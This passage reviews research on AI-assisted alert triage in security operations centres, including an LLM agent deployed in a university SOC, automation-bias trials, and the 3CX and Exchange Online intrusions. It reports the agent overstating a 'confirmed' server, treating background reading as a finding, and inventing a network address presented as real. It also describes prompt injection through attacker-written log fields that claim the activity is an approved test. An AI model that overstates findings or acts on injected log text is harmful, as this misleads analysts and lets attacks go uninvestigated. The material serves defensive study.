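The probability of a right verdict rose from 82% without the procedure to 92% with it. The paper describes analysts with the procedure as 2.5 times more likely to be right, but that figure compares the odds, which were 92 to 8 (11.5) with the procedure and 82 to 18 (about 4.6) without it. The entire improvement was in alerts worth escalating, where mistakes are most dangerous.

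The analysts' notes suggest how the procedure helped. Without it, they typically dismissed an alert after a single check. One dismissed a backdoor alert because the connection had only ten packets, below the analyst's minimum of 50. That minimum came from judging password-guessing attempts and had nothing to do with backdoors. An analyst who used the procedure noted that another type of alert "is never interesting for us", but escalated the alert because of the other evidence.

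The comparison has weaknesses. The first five recruits used the procedure and the next five did not, so the recruits were not assigned at random. The first group also received extra training. The senior analyst who supplied the right answers appears to have helped design the procedure, so analysts trained in it may have been more likely to agree with those answers. The researchers did not measure whether the procedure took more time, and they scored verdicts but not reasons.

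They later built the procedure into a SIEM. In *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (2025), Kersten, Darré and colleagues tested this version on 54 students, 24 with the tool and 30 without, and scored their understanding separately from their verdicts. None of the differences in verdicts was statistically significant. On the one real attack, 67% of the students with the tool were right, against 83% of those without it. But five of the eight who got it wrong with the tool had found the key fact, that the attacker had connected to the machine, compared with one of the five who got it wrong without the tool. Unlike Moosmann's analysts, who often had the right verdict without the reason, these students had an important part of the reason and still reached the wrong verdict. They may not have known what this SOC considers worth escalating.

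The tool also introduced a new source of error. Several of its ready-made searches covered only the 30 minutes before and after an alert. In a separate trial with four SOC analysts, one found no relevant activity in the half hour after an alert for a real attack and took this as evidence that the alert was harmless. The analyst could have widened the search. A tool that gathers evidence should therefore show which period and sources it has searched, so that analysts don't mistake a gap in the search for an absence of activity.

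In the field study of junior analysts, four other analysts used the tool for 36 investigations. They considered earlier or related alerts in 89% of the investigations, compared with 48% for the analysts without the tool. On attack alerts, they needed a median of 5.5 actions instead of 8. The tool may not account for the whole difference, because the two groups were different people tested about a year apart. On some trivial alerts, the analysts with the tool also kept looking for evidence after they had found enough to dismiss the alert.

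### Learning which context to show

Another approach is to predict which information an analyst will need. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from past investigations which groups of data an analyst consults for each kind of alert. It then suggests those groups for new alerts, with SHAP scores as evidence for and against each possible type of attack, but does not recommend a verdict.

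Records of real investigations are scarce, so the researchers trained ContextBuddy to imitate how simulated analysts requested data. These analysts were programs that could ask for groups of data, such as packet counts or traffic content, before classifying an event. They earned rewards for correct, confident answers and lost points for requesting the same data twice.

Thirteen people then used it to classify events from public datasets. Only one had ever used an intrusion detection system. Each person judged four alerts in each of three conditions:

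| What participants saw | Right verdicts | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only ContextBuddy's selection | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| The selection, with the option of viewing all the data | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

Participants got 45 of 52 verdicts right when they saw only the selection, compared with 34 when they saw all the data. Accuracy was 21.1 percentage points higher, and they took 24% less time. Seven of the 11 additional right verdicts concerned harmless events that the AI tended to confuse with attacks. Nobody had classified these correctly with all the data.

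The advantage disappeared when participants could switch back to all the data. This condition always came last, so they may have been tired. But they also reported that the two views sometimes suggested different answers, and they had too little expertise to choose between them. Hiding data may help beginners in an experiment, but it is riskier in a SOC, where the deciding fact could be hidden. ContextBuddy could select only from measurements in the datasets, which had no equivalent of an asset database. In this form, it could not have shown Moosmann's analysts that the scan came from the organisation's own scanner.

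Singh and colleagues did not score participants' reasons, so the higher accuracy does not show that people understood the alerts better. They plan to test ContextBuddy with professional analysts.

Training the assistant on real investigations would teach it the analysts' omissions as well as their skills. The junior analysts in the field study almost never searched an alert's history, so an assistant that imitated them would rarely suggest it. The simulated analysts learned from known right answers, which real analysts often never receive. Training could be limited to alerts whose cause someone later confirmed, but as at NCSA, the cause of many alerts may never be known.

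## An AI assistant in a working security centre

ContextBuddy could only choose among measurements in a dataset. A language model that can operate a SOC's own tools can also search the logs and look up what a machine is and who owns it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes such a system from design to daily use. Two doctoral students worked for about 14 months as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university, where most other analysts were also students. They found that analysts spent much of each shift moving values by hand between browser tabs and waiting for results, and only a small part of it deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion.

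The research team built an AI agent called the SOC AI Companion to take over the copying. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and runs other programs. For the last four months, the more experienced analysts could use the Companion on real tickets if they wished.

### How the Companion investigates an alert

The Companion follows a pattern called ReAct (reasoning and acting). The model writes down what it still needs to know, runs a tool to find out, reads the result, and repeats this until it can write a report. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a workshop paper from February 2026, show an early version at work on a real alert. A signature had fired because a machine contacted a domain associated with a backdoor called SteamCleanup. The Companion took six steps:

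1. Search the network logs for the connection.
2. Look up the domain and its address on VirusTotal, a site that collects the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. Search a second log system for the machine's internal address.
4. Find out which device had that internal address at the time.
5. Look up the device's owner.
6. Write a report, which concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain.

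The report called the domain a "confirmed" control server, but 17 of 95 scanners flagging it isn't enough to confirm that. None of the six steps examined the programs running on the machine. A reader can see both problems because the report includes the results of each search.

The model can only call functions from a fixed list, and the software checks the form of each request before running it. All the functions are read-only, so the Companion cannot close a ticket, disable an account or change a setting. A run that goes wrong wastes some time but does no damage to the SOC's systems. The model runs on a computer inside the SOC, which keeps internal addresses and people's names off outside servers but limits the model's size. For most of the study it was GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters and is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

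The interface shows and saves every step, including the model's reasoning, each tool it ran and the raw response. This is an evidence trail, a record of which data a tool consulted, what each source returned and which claim depends on it. The raw responses are the most dependable part because they come from the tools, while the written reasoning is generated by the model.

Analysts can also rewrite the instructions the model receives at the start of each investigation. These specify the order in which it tries the tools, when it should abandon a line of inquiry, and how it should lay out the report. Some analysts kept several versions and switched between them.

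### What analysts kept and what they cut

The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation, including "no action" | 74 | 69% |

Analysts used the assistant's draft word for word on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and wrote their own report on 10. They typically kept almost all of a draft, and when they disliked one they tended to start again rather than edit it.

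On the other 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. In two of these cases, someone had already dealt with the problem. Analysts never added an action that the Companion had not proposed.

The paper's figures for the verdicts work out as follows:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
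| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts closed 26 of the tickets in the middle row as benign and deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain from each one. They often had a good reason for closing the alert, but unless they wrote it down, someone who reads the ticket after a break-in will see only "benign" and won't know that the evidence was inconclusive. The Companion's logs still recorded its uncertainty, but managers were not allowed to read them, to protect the analysts in the study.

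### Tunnels, a stealer and an invented domain

Fifteen of the 26 tickets came from a single signature. Cloudflare offers a free "tunnel" that makes a program on a private network reachable from outside. By default, the tunnel's address is four common words joined by hyphens. Developers use these tunnels to show each other unfinished work, and attackers use them to control hijacked machines. The signature matches the address, which looks the same whether a developer or an attacker is using the tunnel.

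The Companion could not determine from its searches which it was, so its verdict was "uncertain". The analysts knew that students at this university run their own devices and that it is normal for a student to set up a tunnel, but this information was not in any of the tools.

This local knowledge of a base rate makes "benign" the best guess for every tunnel, including the rare one that belongs to an intruder. Similarly, in 2023 the good reputation of the phone-software company 3CX made alarms about its program look false. If an analyst added "tunnels are harmless here" to the instructions, the Companion would probably stop reporting doubt about any of them. A more careful instruction would tie the verdict to the device's owner, which the Companion could already look up, so that a tunnel on a payroll server would need an explanation even though one on a student's laptop is ordinary.

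On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". The researchers consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. The signature behind the alert exists because infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data, also use such sites. The alert included a link to a VirusTotal page about one infostealer as background. The Companion reported that infostealer as though it were on the computer, even though its own draft included the result of a search of the computer's activity, which had found no match.

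The other six were matters of judgement. In four of them, traffic from an address with a clean reputation at a large cloud provider matched a malware signature, and the firewall had already blocked it. The Companion gave more weight to the signature match, while the analysts gave more weight to the block.

The researchers also found one case in which the Companion made up an address. In its draft for a ticket about a tunnel, it named a four-word address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address had exactly the form that the signature describes, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

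### Why a captured page is better evidence than a sentence

At first the Companion reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. In the first four weeks they ran only three tickets.

On 28 May the researchers added a separate program that opens the page of each source the Companion consults in a browser and takes a screenshot for the report. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets they ran after this change. In the last four weeks of the record, the Companion handled nearly half of the SOC's tickets. Three tickets are too few for a fair comparison, and the researchers also improved the layout of the reports in July, so the screenshots may not be the only reason for these results. But analysts already attached screenshots to the reports they wrote by hand, so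 it is plausible that they wanted the same from the Companion.

A language model can write "17 of 95 scanners flagged this domain" without having checked, and a reader can't tell from the sentence. The model in this system worked only with text and could not produce images, so a screenshot in the report showed that the browser program had visited the page. The screenshot is trustworthy because it came from the browser program, not because it is an image. A system whose model could create or alter images would have to keep the captured pages out of the model's reach to offer the same assurance.

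The raw responses in the evidence trail have the same origin as a screenshot and are equally trustworthy, but an analyst can read a screenshot in seconds and put it straight into the ticket.

A screenshot shows what a source displayed, but not whether the search was the right one. In the infostealer case, a screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have been genuine but unrelated to the computer in the alert. Screenshots can help analysts catch this kind of mistake too if they include the search itself. One analyst saw an empty result in a screenshot and told the Companion that it was empty because the search had covered only one type of log.

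### Time saved, and accuracy that nobody measured

For the workshop paper, the two researchers processed eight tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the Companion. They were faster with the Companion on seven. Banstola and colleagues report that it cut the time by about 40% on average, though the times they list add up to a 36% reduction. The order mattered a great deal, because a second attempt at a ticket is easier. The Companion took 56% less time when they had already done the ticket by hand, but only 4% less when they used it first. On first attempts alone, a ticket took about 10 minutes with the Companion and 16 without, but these were different tickets.

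In the later study, the three analysts who used the Companion most closed their tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The researchers estimate that it saved them 30 to 50% of their time, but this relies on the analysts' memories because no system recorded how long tickets took without the Companion. One analyst had estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, so the 20.6-minute median is hard to interpret. Another reported using the time saved to look at tickets in more depth.

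Analysts changed the drafts less when they had written the instructions themselves. On those 55 tickets, the median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 98%, compared with 70% on the 38 tickets that used the original instructions. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it names the same addresses and signatures. The researchers see the higher similarity as a sign that adapting the tool builds trust. It also means that the instructions led the Companion to write what a particular analyst would have written. If that analyst tends to skip a check, the instructions may well omit it too, and the draft will look complete to the analyst, who is the only person who reads it.

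None of these figures measures whether the verdicts were right. Nobody outside the study reinvestigated the tickets, and the analysts had read the Companion's reasoning before they decided, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also chose which tickets to give it and may have avoided those they expected it to handle badly. Three people account for 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers had built the system and worked alongside the people they were studying. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about the infostealer, but someone would still have to give it the information about the students' tunnels.

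### Incident summaries at Google

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, did check drafts for errors. They studied a simpler task, summarising a finished investigation whose facts are all in the ticket. The study involved 18 security analysts at Google and used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023.

In the first experiment, analysts compared a colleague's original summary with one by Gemini 1.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons. They said the model had left out something important in 35% of cases and got a fact wrong in 42%. One of its summaries implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when the first stage had run and only the second had failed. Another stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, which appeared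 nowhere in the ticket.

The instructions, which were to write two or three sentences without technical words, may have caused part of the problem. The model is also from 2024 and well behind those available now, so the error rates are probably out of date.

Analysts then edited 75 of the model's drafts. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of them and typically changed about a quarter of the text. Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). The writers of the originals may have been in more of a hurry, since they wrote them on ordinary working days, and the preferences don't measure how many errors remained. Still, the result suggests that a faulty draft can become a good report if someone who has read the evidence corrects it.

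The Google analysts had instructions to edit the drafts, whereas those at the university mostly accepted or discarded them. One Google analyst valued writing summaries as a chance to confirm that the investigation had answered all its original questions and that "everything adds up". Analysts who paste in a draft without editing it lose that chance to check the investigation.

### A fixed workflow instead of a free agent

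*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a workflow that gives the model less freedom than the Companion has. A program first counts the events and alerts on a web server and lists the busiest addresses. A language model then picks up to four ready-made database searches, may add one of its own, and chooses keywords to look for in the text logs. A second call to the model summarises the results. A third gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round.

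The researchers ran this on half an hour of logs that included an attack and half an hour without one, 100 times each with four small models. For comparison, the same models gave a verdict from the alert and the opening counts alone. The table shows the combined results for all four models.

| Logs | Method | Malicious | Benign | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Counts only | 0 | 136 | 264 |
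| Attack | Workflow | 370 | 7 | 23 |
| No attack | Counts only | 0 | 177 | 223 |
| No attack | Workflow | 2 | 226 | 172 |

The models recognised the attack in 93% of runs with the workflow and in none without it. The paper's text says that all the models classed the attack as benign when they had only the counts, but its table shows that about two thirds of these verdicts were "uncertain", which would still have sent the alert to a person. The models in the simpler setup also could not search the logs, so the test shows the value of looking at evidence, but not that a fixed procedure is better than an agent that chooses its own steps.

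The workflow did less well on harmless logs. It almost never raised a false alarm, but it reached the right verdict in only 57% of runs. GPT-5-mini, the only model to recognise the attack every time, labelled the harmless logs "uncertain" every time, so it would have saved analysts no work on false alarms. All 800 workflow runs used logs from the same two half-hour periods on one server, and the alert was invented and consisted only of the words "Suspicious behaviour".

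One of the printed summaries shows why a correct verdict still needs checking. It correctly reports 286 failed sign-ins to one account, but lists their source, 127.0.0.1, as an address connected with the attack. Every computer uses that address for itself. The sign-ins probably reached the server from outside and passed through another program on it, so the address does not show where the attacker was.

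### When the machine says "harmless"

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output despite evidence to the contrary. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the tool did not raise it. In a SOC, the most dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong verdict of "harmless".

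Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured this for an agent sold by Microsoft, where Bono works. The agent judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Professional analysts, 167 in all, sorted 25 such emails each. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open its explanation, and a control group of 52 worked without it. (A third group received the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent.)

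The agent had judged all the test emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. To create a false "harmless" verdict, he reversed the agent's verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation written for a similar but harmless one. He made sure no detail in the explanation plainly contradicted the email the analyst saw.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts wrong, with the agent | Analysts wrong, without it |
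|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant, and both arose because analysts tended to agree when the agent called an email harmless. This prevented many false alarms but also made analysts 2.7 times as likely to miss the planted attack. They did not defer in the same way when the agent called an email malicious.

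They had reason to defer to the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, and their pay depended partly on speed. The order of the emails may also have contributed, since the group with the agent first saw the emails it had flagged and saw the planted attack later, among harmless messages.

Experiments in other fields have found weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public switched to an AI's wrong answer in 9% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examining tissue samples gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable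 AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and notes that the evidence is weaker when experts do tasks from their own jobs.

These percentages are not directly comparable with Bono's. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those the AI got right, whereas Bono's 46% counts only emails the agent got wrong. The cadets and the medical experts also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, deciding first is one way to reduce over-reliance. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

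The Companion's screenshots make checking easier. But analysts usually start the Companion and wait for its draft, so they see its verdict before forming their own. A SOC could ask them to take a few seconds to record a first impression while the searches run.

The researchers who built the Companion believe that their analysts did not trust it too much, because the analysts changed verdicts and caught mistakes. This is good evidence that analysts caught alarms the Companion rated too serious, but it does not show whether they would catch attacks it labelled benign. Analysts agreed with all 38 of its "benign" verdicts, and nobody investigated those tickets again, so an attack among them would have gone unnoticed.

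### Log text that an attacker wrote

Some of the text an agent reads comes from the attackers it is supposed to catch. When someone visits a website, the server's log records the page they asked for and the browser name sent with the request. The log of a failed sign-in can include whatever the person typed as a user name. Attackers also choose their file names, email subjects and domain names. Ordinary log software stores this text without acting on it.

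A language model receives its instructions and the log entries as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to follow. An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection, for example by putting a sentence in a log field that says the activity is an approved test and needs no further investigation. The model may treat that sentence as a fact about the network or even as an instruction.

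The infostealer error shows how easily an AI assistant can mistake the purpose of a piece of text. The Companion treated background reading linked in the alert as a finding, even though nobody had written the link to deceive anyone.

Limiting what the agent can do helps with part of the problem. Eilertsen and colleagues give the model's own database search read-only access, within a set period and up to a set number of results, so a manipulated model could not delete records. But the matching log lines still go to the call that writes the summary, and through it they can influence the verdict. Eilertsen and colleagues name prompt injection as a risk that developers still have to address. Read-only access to outside websites carries another risk, because a manipulated agent could include internal data in the look-ups it sends out.

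A safer design marks log text as quotation and shows it to the analyst in its original field. The agent also never closes an alert based on text an outsider could have written. If a log entry contains a claim that a scan is an approved test, the agent should check the SOC's own records for the approval.

### How far SOCs let agents close alerts

Many SOCs would like an agent to finish at least the easy cases alone. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. An agent that wrongly closes a few of these may still find attacks that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

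Practitioners were cautious until at least autumn 2025. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts about language models from security forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Only five described handing whole classes of routine work to a model with little human involvement. In one, a security chief said the system could cut computers off the network and disable accounts. Another practitioner's team let a model assess noisy, low-impact alerts and had people look only at the outliers.

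Most posters who mentioned autonomy opposed it, and 55 of the 58 opinions on reliability were negative. One poster's team spent almost four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Alert triage was the most discussed use overall, but among posters who said they already used the tools, writing scripts and reports came up more often. Mistakes are easier to see in that work. Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, and Reddit users are probably more interested in new technology than their coworkers are.

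Use has grown since then, and so have complaints. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports a SANS survey of 536 professionals in which 78% said they actively used AI in their security work, up from half the year before. Sixty-three percent reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, including confident but wrong answers.

Reliable figures are lacking on how many of the SOCs that use AI let it close alerts. The clearest example of AI doing so is the Microsoft agent, which by late 2025 was closing emails it judged harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with such verdicts anyway. Yet 54% of the analysts who saw a planted false "harmless" verdict still recognised the attack, which they could not have done if the agent had closed the email.

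When analysts see only the emails the agent flags, how many malicious ones they miss depends on the agent's accuracy. When it made no mistakes, these analysts found more malicious emails than those who checked every email unaided. When it caught 80% of malicious emails, which is close to what Microsoft measured on large samples, they found 70%, compared with 79% for the unaided group, though that gap may be due to chance. The analysts who saw only flagged emails also raised far fewer false alarms and worked much faster. This can be a reasonable trade-off for reported phishing, where a SOC might otherwise not look at every email. It would be harder to defend for alerts about a server that holds customers' data.

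Antipov (2026) recommends letting an AI agent investigate freely within permissions set in advance, but restricting its right to block systems or close cases much more tightly. The article, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre: where autonomy ends and risk begins"), appeared in October on the Russian site SecurityLab. Antipov warns especially against concluding that there are "no signs of attack" when a log never arrived. Antipov also notes that an agent may be right to close one alert while related events still need investigation.

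SecurityBrief UK describes a model in which uncertain findings go to people, who also review the low-severity alerts the agent has closed. These reviews can show whether the agent's reasons are sound. But attacks are so rare among closed alerts that a small random sample will seldom contain one, as with DeepCASE's groups. A SOC can learn more by staging harmless attacks and counting how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes.

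## Two intrusions and what was learned from them

When an analyst wrongly dismisses an attack, nobody may ever find out. Two intrusions in 2023 are exceptions, because later investigations showed both what people could see at the time and what was happening. In one, security software blocked a tampered telephone program, and its maker's support staff treated the alarms as mistakes. In the other, spies read US government email, and the State Department caught them with a log that few, if any, of the other victims had.

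### 3CX: a week of alarms about a genuine update

3CX sells software for office telephone systems. It had more than 600,000 customers and 12 million daily users, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*. In March 2023 3CX sent customers updates of its desktop app that contained malware. This was a supply-chain attack, in which victims install the malware themselves because it comes from a supplier they trust.

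BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023) reports that at least one tampered copy was signed on 3 March with a genuine 3CX certificate, which the company had also used for older versions. A digital signature shows whose certificate signed a file and that the file has not changed since.

On 22 March, SentinelOne (2023), which makes EDR software, began to see a spike in behavioural detections of the app, which are triggered by what a program does. By default, the software stopped the app from running and quarantined it. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum, "Is anyone else seeing this issue with other A/V vendors?"

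Other customers raised the same concern over the following week. TechTarget reported that the forum's moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company.

On 29 March, CrowdStrike (2023), another security company, announced that the signed app was contacting attacker-controlled servers and installing more malware. In a few cases, a person was operating the victim's computer directly. SentinelOne and Sophos published warnings the same day. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* reports the chief executive as saying that 3CX received a report of the problem that evening. By then, customers had been posting about it for a week. Both accounts could be true if the forum's staff had not passed the posts on.

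On 30 March, 3CX admitted a "security issue" in two Windows versions of its app and traced it to a library, a ready-made component bundled with the app. Later that day, 3CX said Mac versions were also affected, hired the investigation firm Mandiant and told customers to uninstall the app. It also released a replacement but warned there was "no guarantee" it was secure.

CrowdStrike finished analysing the installer on 31 March and confirmed that it was itself malicious. The malware's encryption key and the way it contacted its servers matched those used in a 7 March campaign that CrowdStrike attributed to a North Korean group. On 1 April, 3CX corrected its list of affected versions because one Mac version had shipped in an earlier update than the company had thought.

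### What the alert displayed, and what it left out

SentinelOne labelled the app "penetration framework or shellcode". A penetration framework is a toolkit for breaking into computers, and shellcode is a small piece of machine code that attackers typically run inside another program. The label was a fair description of the attack, but it did not identify which part of the app contained the code or what the code did. Other products' labels were even less informative. ESET called the app "Win64/Agent.CFM" and Sophos called it "Troj/Loader-AF".

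A false alarm would have carried the same label. 3CX had built its app on Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology, and Electron programs routinely generate machine code in memory as they run. A behavioural detector could plausibly mistake this for an attack. The program was also familiar and had a valid signature, and the complaints mostly concerned one security product. "False positive" was therefore a reasonable first guess, but not a good enough reason to close the matter.

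The table shows how four possible checks would have helped someone who saw the alert on 22 March.

| Check | Result | Value on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Yes | None, because a false alarm about a real update would give the same result |
| Does the app contact suspicious servers? | Not for about seven days | Misleading, if the analyst stopped watching too soon |
| Do other security products flag it? | Several did by the end of the month | Good evidence, but perhaps not yet available |
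| Does the bundled library match a clean copy? | No | Very strong evidence, but the comparison takes skill |

The valid signature made a fake copy from another website unlikely. It did not change the odds that the alert was real, because malware carries the supplier's signature when attackers have got into the supplier's own systems.

Huntress, which also examined the malware, found that it waited seven days before contacting its servers, so even a careful analyst who ran the app on a test machine for an afternoon would have seen no suspicious connections. Elastic warned its customers that alerts might not appear until the week had passed, and told them not to create exceptions for these alerts.

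3CX was in the best position to compare the library, since it knew which components it had meant to include. But as Sophos points out, a company that builds on Electron is unlikely to have time to check every change to the volunteers' code. A comparison with 3CX's own build would also have been useless because the attackers had altered it, so 3CX needed a clean copy from elsewhere.

Customers could more simply have left the app in quarantine until someone could explain the code. 3CX estimated that its web version did 95% of what the desktop app did, so waiting would have disrupted most offices little. An analyst can leave a block in place without being sure that the alert is real, because the decision also depends on how much harm would come from blocking safe software or allowing malicious software.

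### Where the tampered app came from

Mandiant traced the intrusion to an employee's personal computer. In 2022, the employee had installed X_TRADER, a program for financial traders, from its maker's website (3CX, *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*). That installer contained malware too. The maker had discontinued X_TRADER in April 2020 but left it on the site (Zero Day, *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*). The exact download date is unknown, but Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* places it before August 2022.

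The attackers stole the employee's work credentials and used them two days later to enter 3CX's network through its VPN, the remote-access connection for staff. They eventually reached the systems 3CX used to build its Windows and Mac apps. Mandiant published its findings on 20 April 2023 and said it had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another, Krebs on Security (2023) reported.

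The final stage of the malware stole data and saved credentials from web browsers, according to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*. 3CX said the vast majority of computers with the tampered files never received the later stages.

### Exchange Online: one rule and one log

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) documents the second intrusion unusually well. The Board, made up of officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft and several of the victims.

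Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organisations. Signed-in users prove who they are with a token, a piece of data that Microsoft signs with a secret key. Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group linked to the Chinese government, obtained a 2016 signing key and used it to forge tokens. The key was for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, tokens signed with it also gave access to organisations' mailboxes. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

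| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 | Earliest access to mailboxes that Microsoft reported |
| 15 June | The State Department's SOC notices unusual access to its mail systems |
| 16 June | A custom rule raises several alerts, and the department contacts Microsoft |
| 19 June | The department establishes that intruders have read six accounts |
| 23 June | Microsoft tells the Commerce Department that it is a victim too |
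| 24 June | Microsoft disables the stolen key |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers that the intruders' tokens are forgeries |
| 27 June | Microsoft gives the incident its highest urgency rating |
| 11 July | Microsoft publishes its first account |

Microsoft apparently disabled the key two days before it discovered the forgeries, and the Board does not explain the discrepancy. The start date is also uncertain. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, so 15 May may just be about as far back as it could look.

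The State Department's rule, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The department's analysts had used this log to list every application that opened its mailboxes and to establish how each one normally behaved. Their rules raised an alert when an application departed from that baseline, and the alert identified the application and gave details of the mailbox. It was an anomaly detector that people could read, much like the allowlist that Guerra and colleagues tested on program names.

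The alerts of 16 June showed activity that could have been normal. The rule had raised false positives before, and the department rated the alert as moderate, but its analysts investigated anyway, over a holiday weekend. The log showed which mailboxes the intruders had opened, and because the analysts knew the department's work, they quickly recognised that the owners were helping to prepare the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

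### The victims without the log

The State Department had MailItemsAccessed logs because it paid for a premium subscription. Microsoft switched on the detailed logging for the other victims once it had identified them, but it could not give them records of earlier activity because it had never collected them.

Microsoft initially told the Commerce Department that the data theft happened on 21 June, but other logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. Commerce received only part of the data it asked for and could not fully assess the damage. In Britain, the victims also lacked the detailed logs, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. On Microsoft's initial advice, the Centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, wrongly suspecting that the intruders had stolen tokens from them.

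The US cybersecurity agency CISA later simulated the theft with its own tokens and concluded that the intruders must have left entries in MailItemsAccessed. Every victim with the log could therefore have had the evidence, but would still have had to find it in a very large log. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious access to mailboxes.

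Microsoft also had a gap in its own records. It developed 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had got the key, from an insider to a quantum computer that could break its encryption. For each, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had ended up in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program crashes, and that the intruders had most probably taken it from there.

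Microsoft had found no crash dump that contained the key. It realised soon afterwards that the announcement was inaccurate, told the Board so in November, and corrected it publicly on 12 March 2024. For six months, customers had a detailed and plausible explanation that no record supported. They also had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw that allowed the theft, but Microsoft could not have known this without knowing how the theft had happened.

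### Better reasons or better records

At 3CX, the alarm was correct but came with little reason to believe it. A better explanation might have shortened the week of confusion, for example by identifying the altered library and the code hidden in it. At the Commerce Department, there was no alarm to explain. If a classifier had examined the department's ordinary logs and labelled the activity normal, even a perfectly faithful explanation would have listed only the features behind that label, not the evidence of the intrusion, which nobody had recorded.

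Most of the Board's advice on logs therefore concerns what cloud providers record and who can see it. Providers should log every access to a customer's business data, including their own, keep the logs for at least six months, and give customers the logs at no extra charge. Some mailboxes in this intrusion were open for at least six weeks, so six months of logs would have covered it, but 30 days might not have.

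The Board set a higher standard for signing keys. Providers should log all access to each key and keep the records while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. After an earlier attack, Google had already redesigned its systems to rely as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry, so the system can recognise it without any model of normal behaviour.

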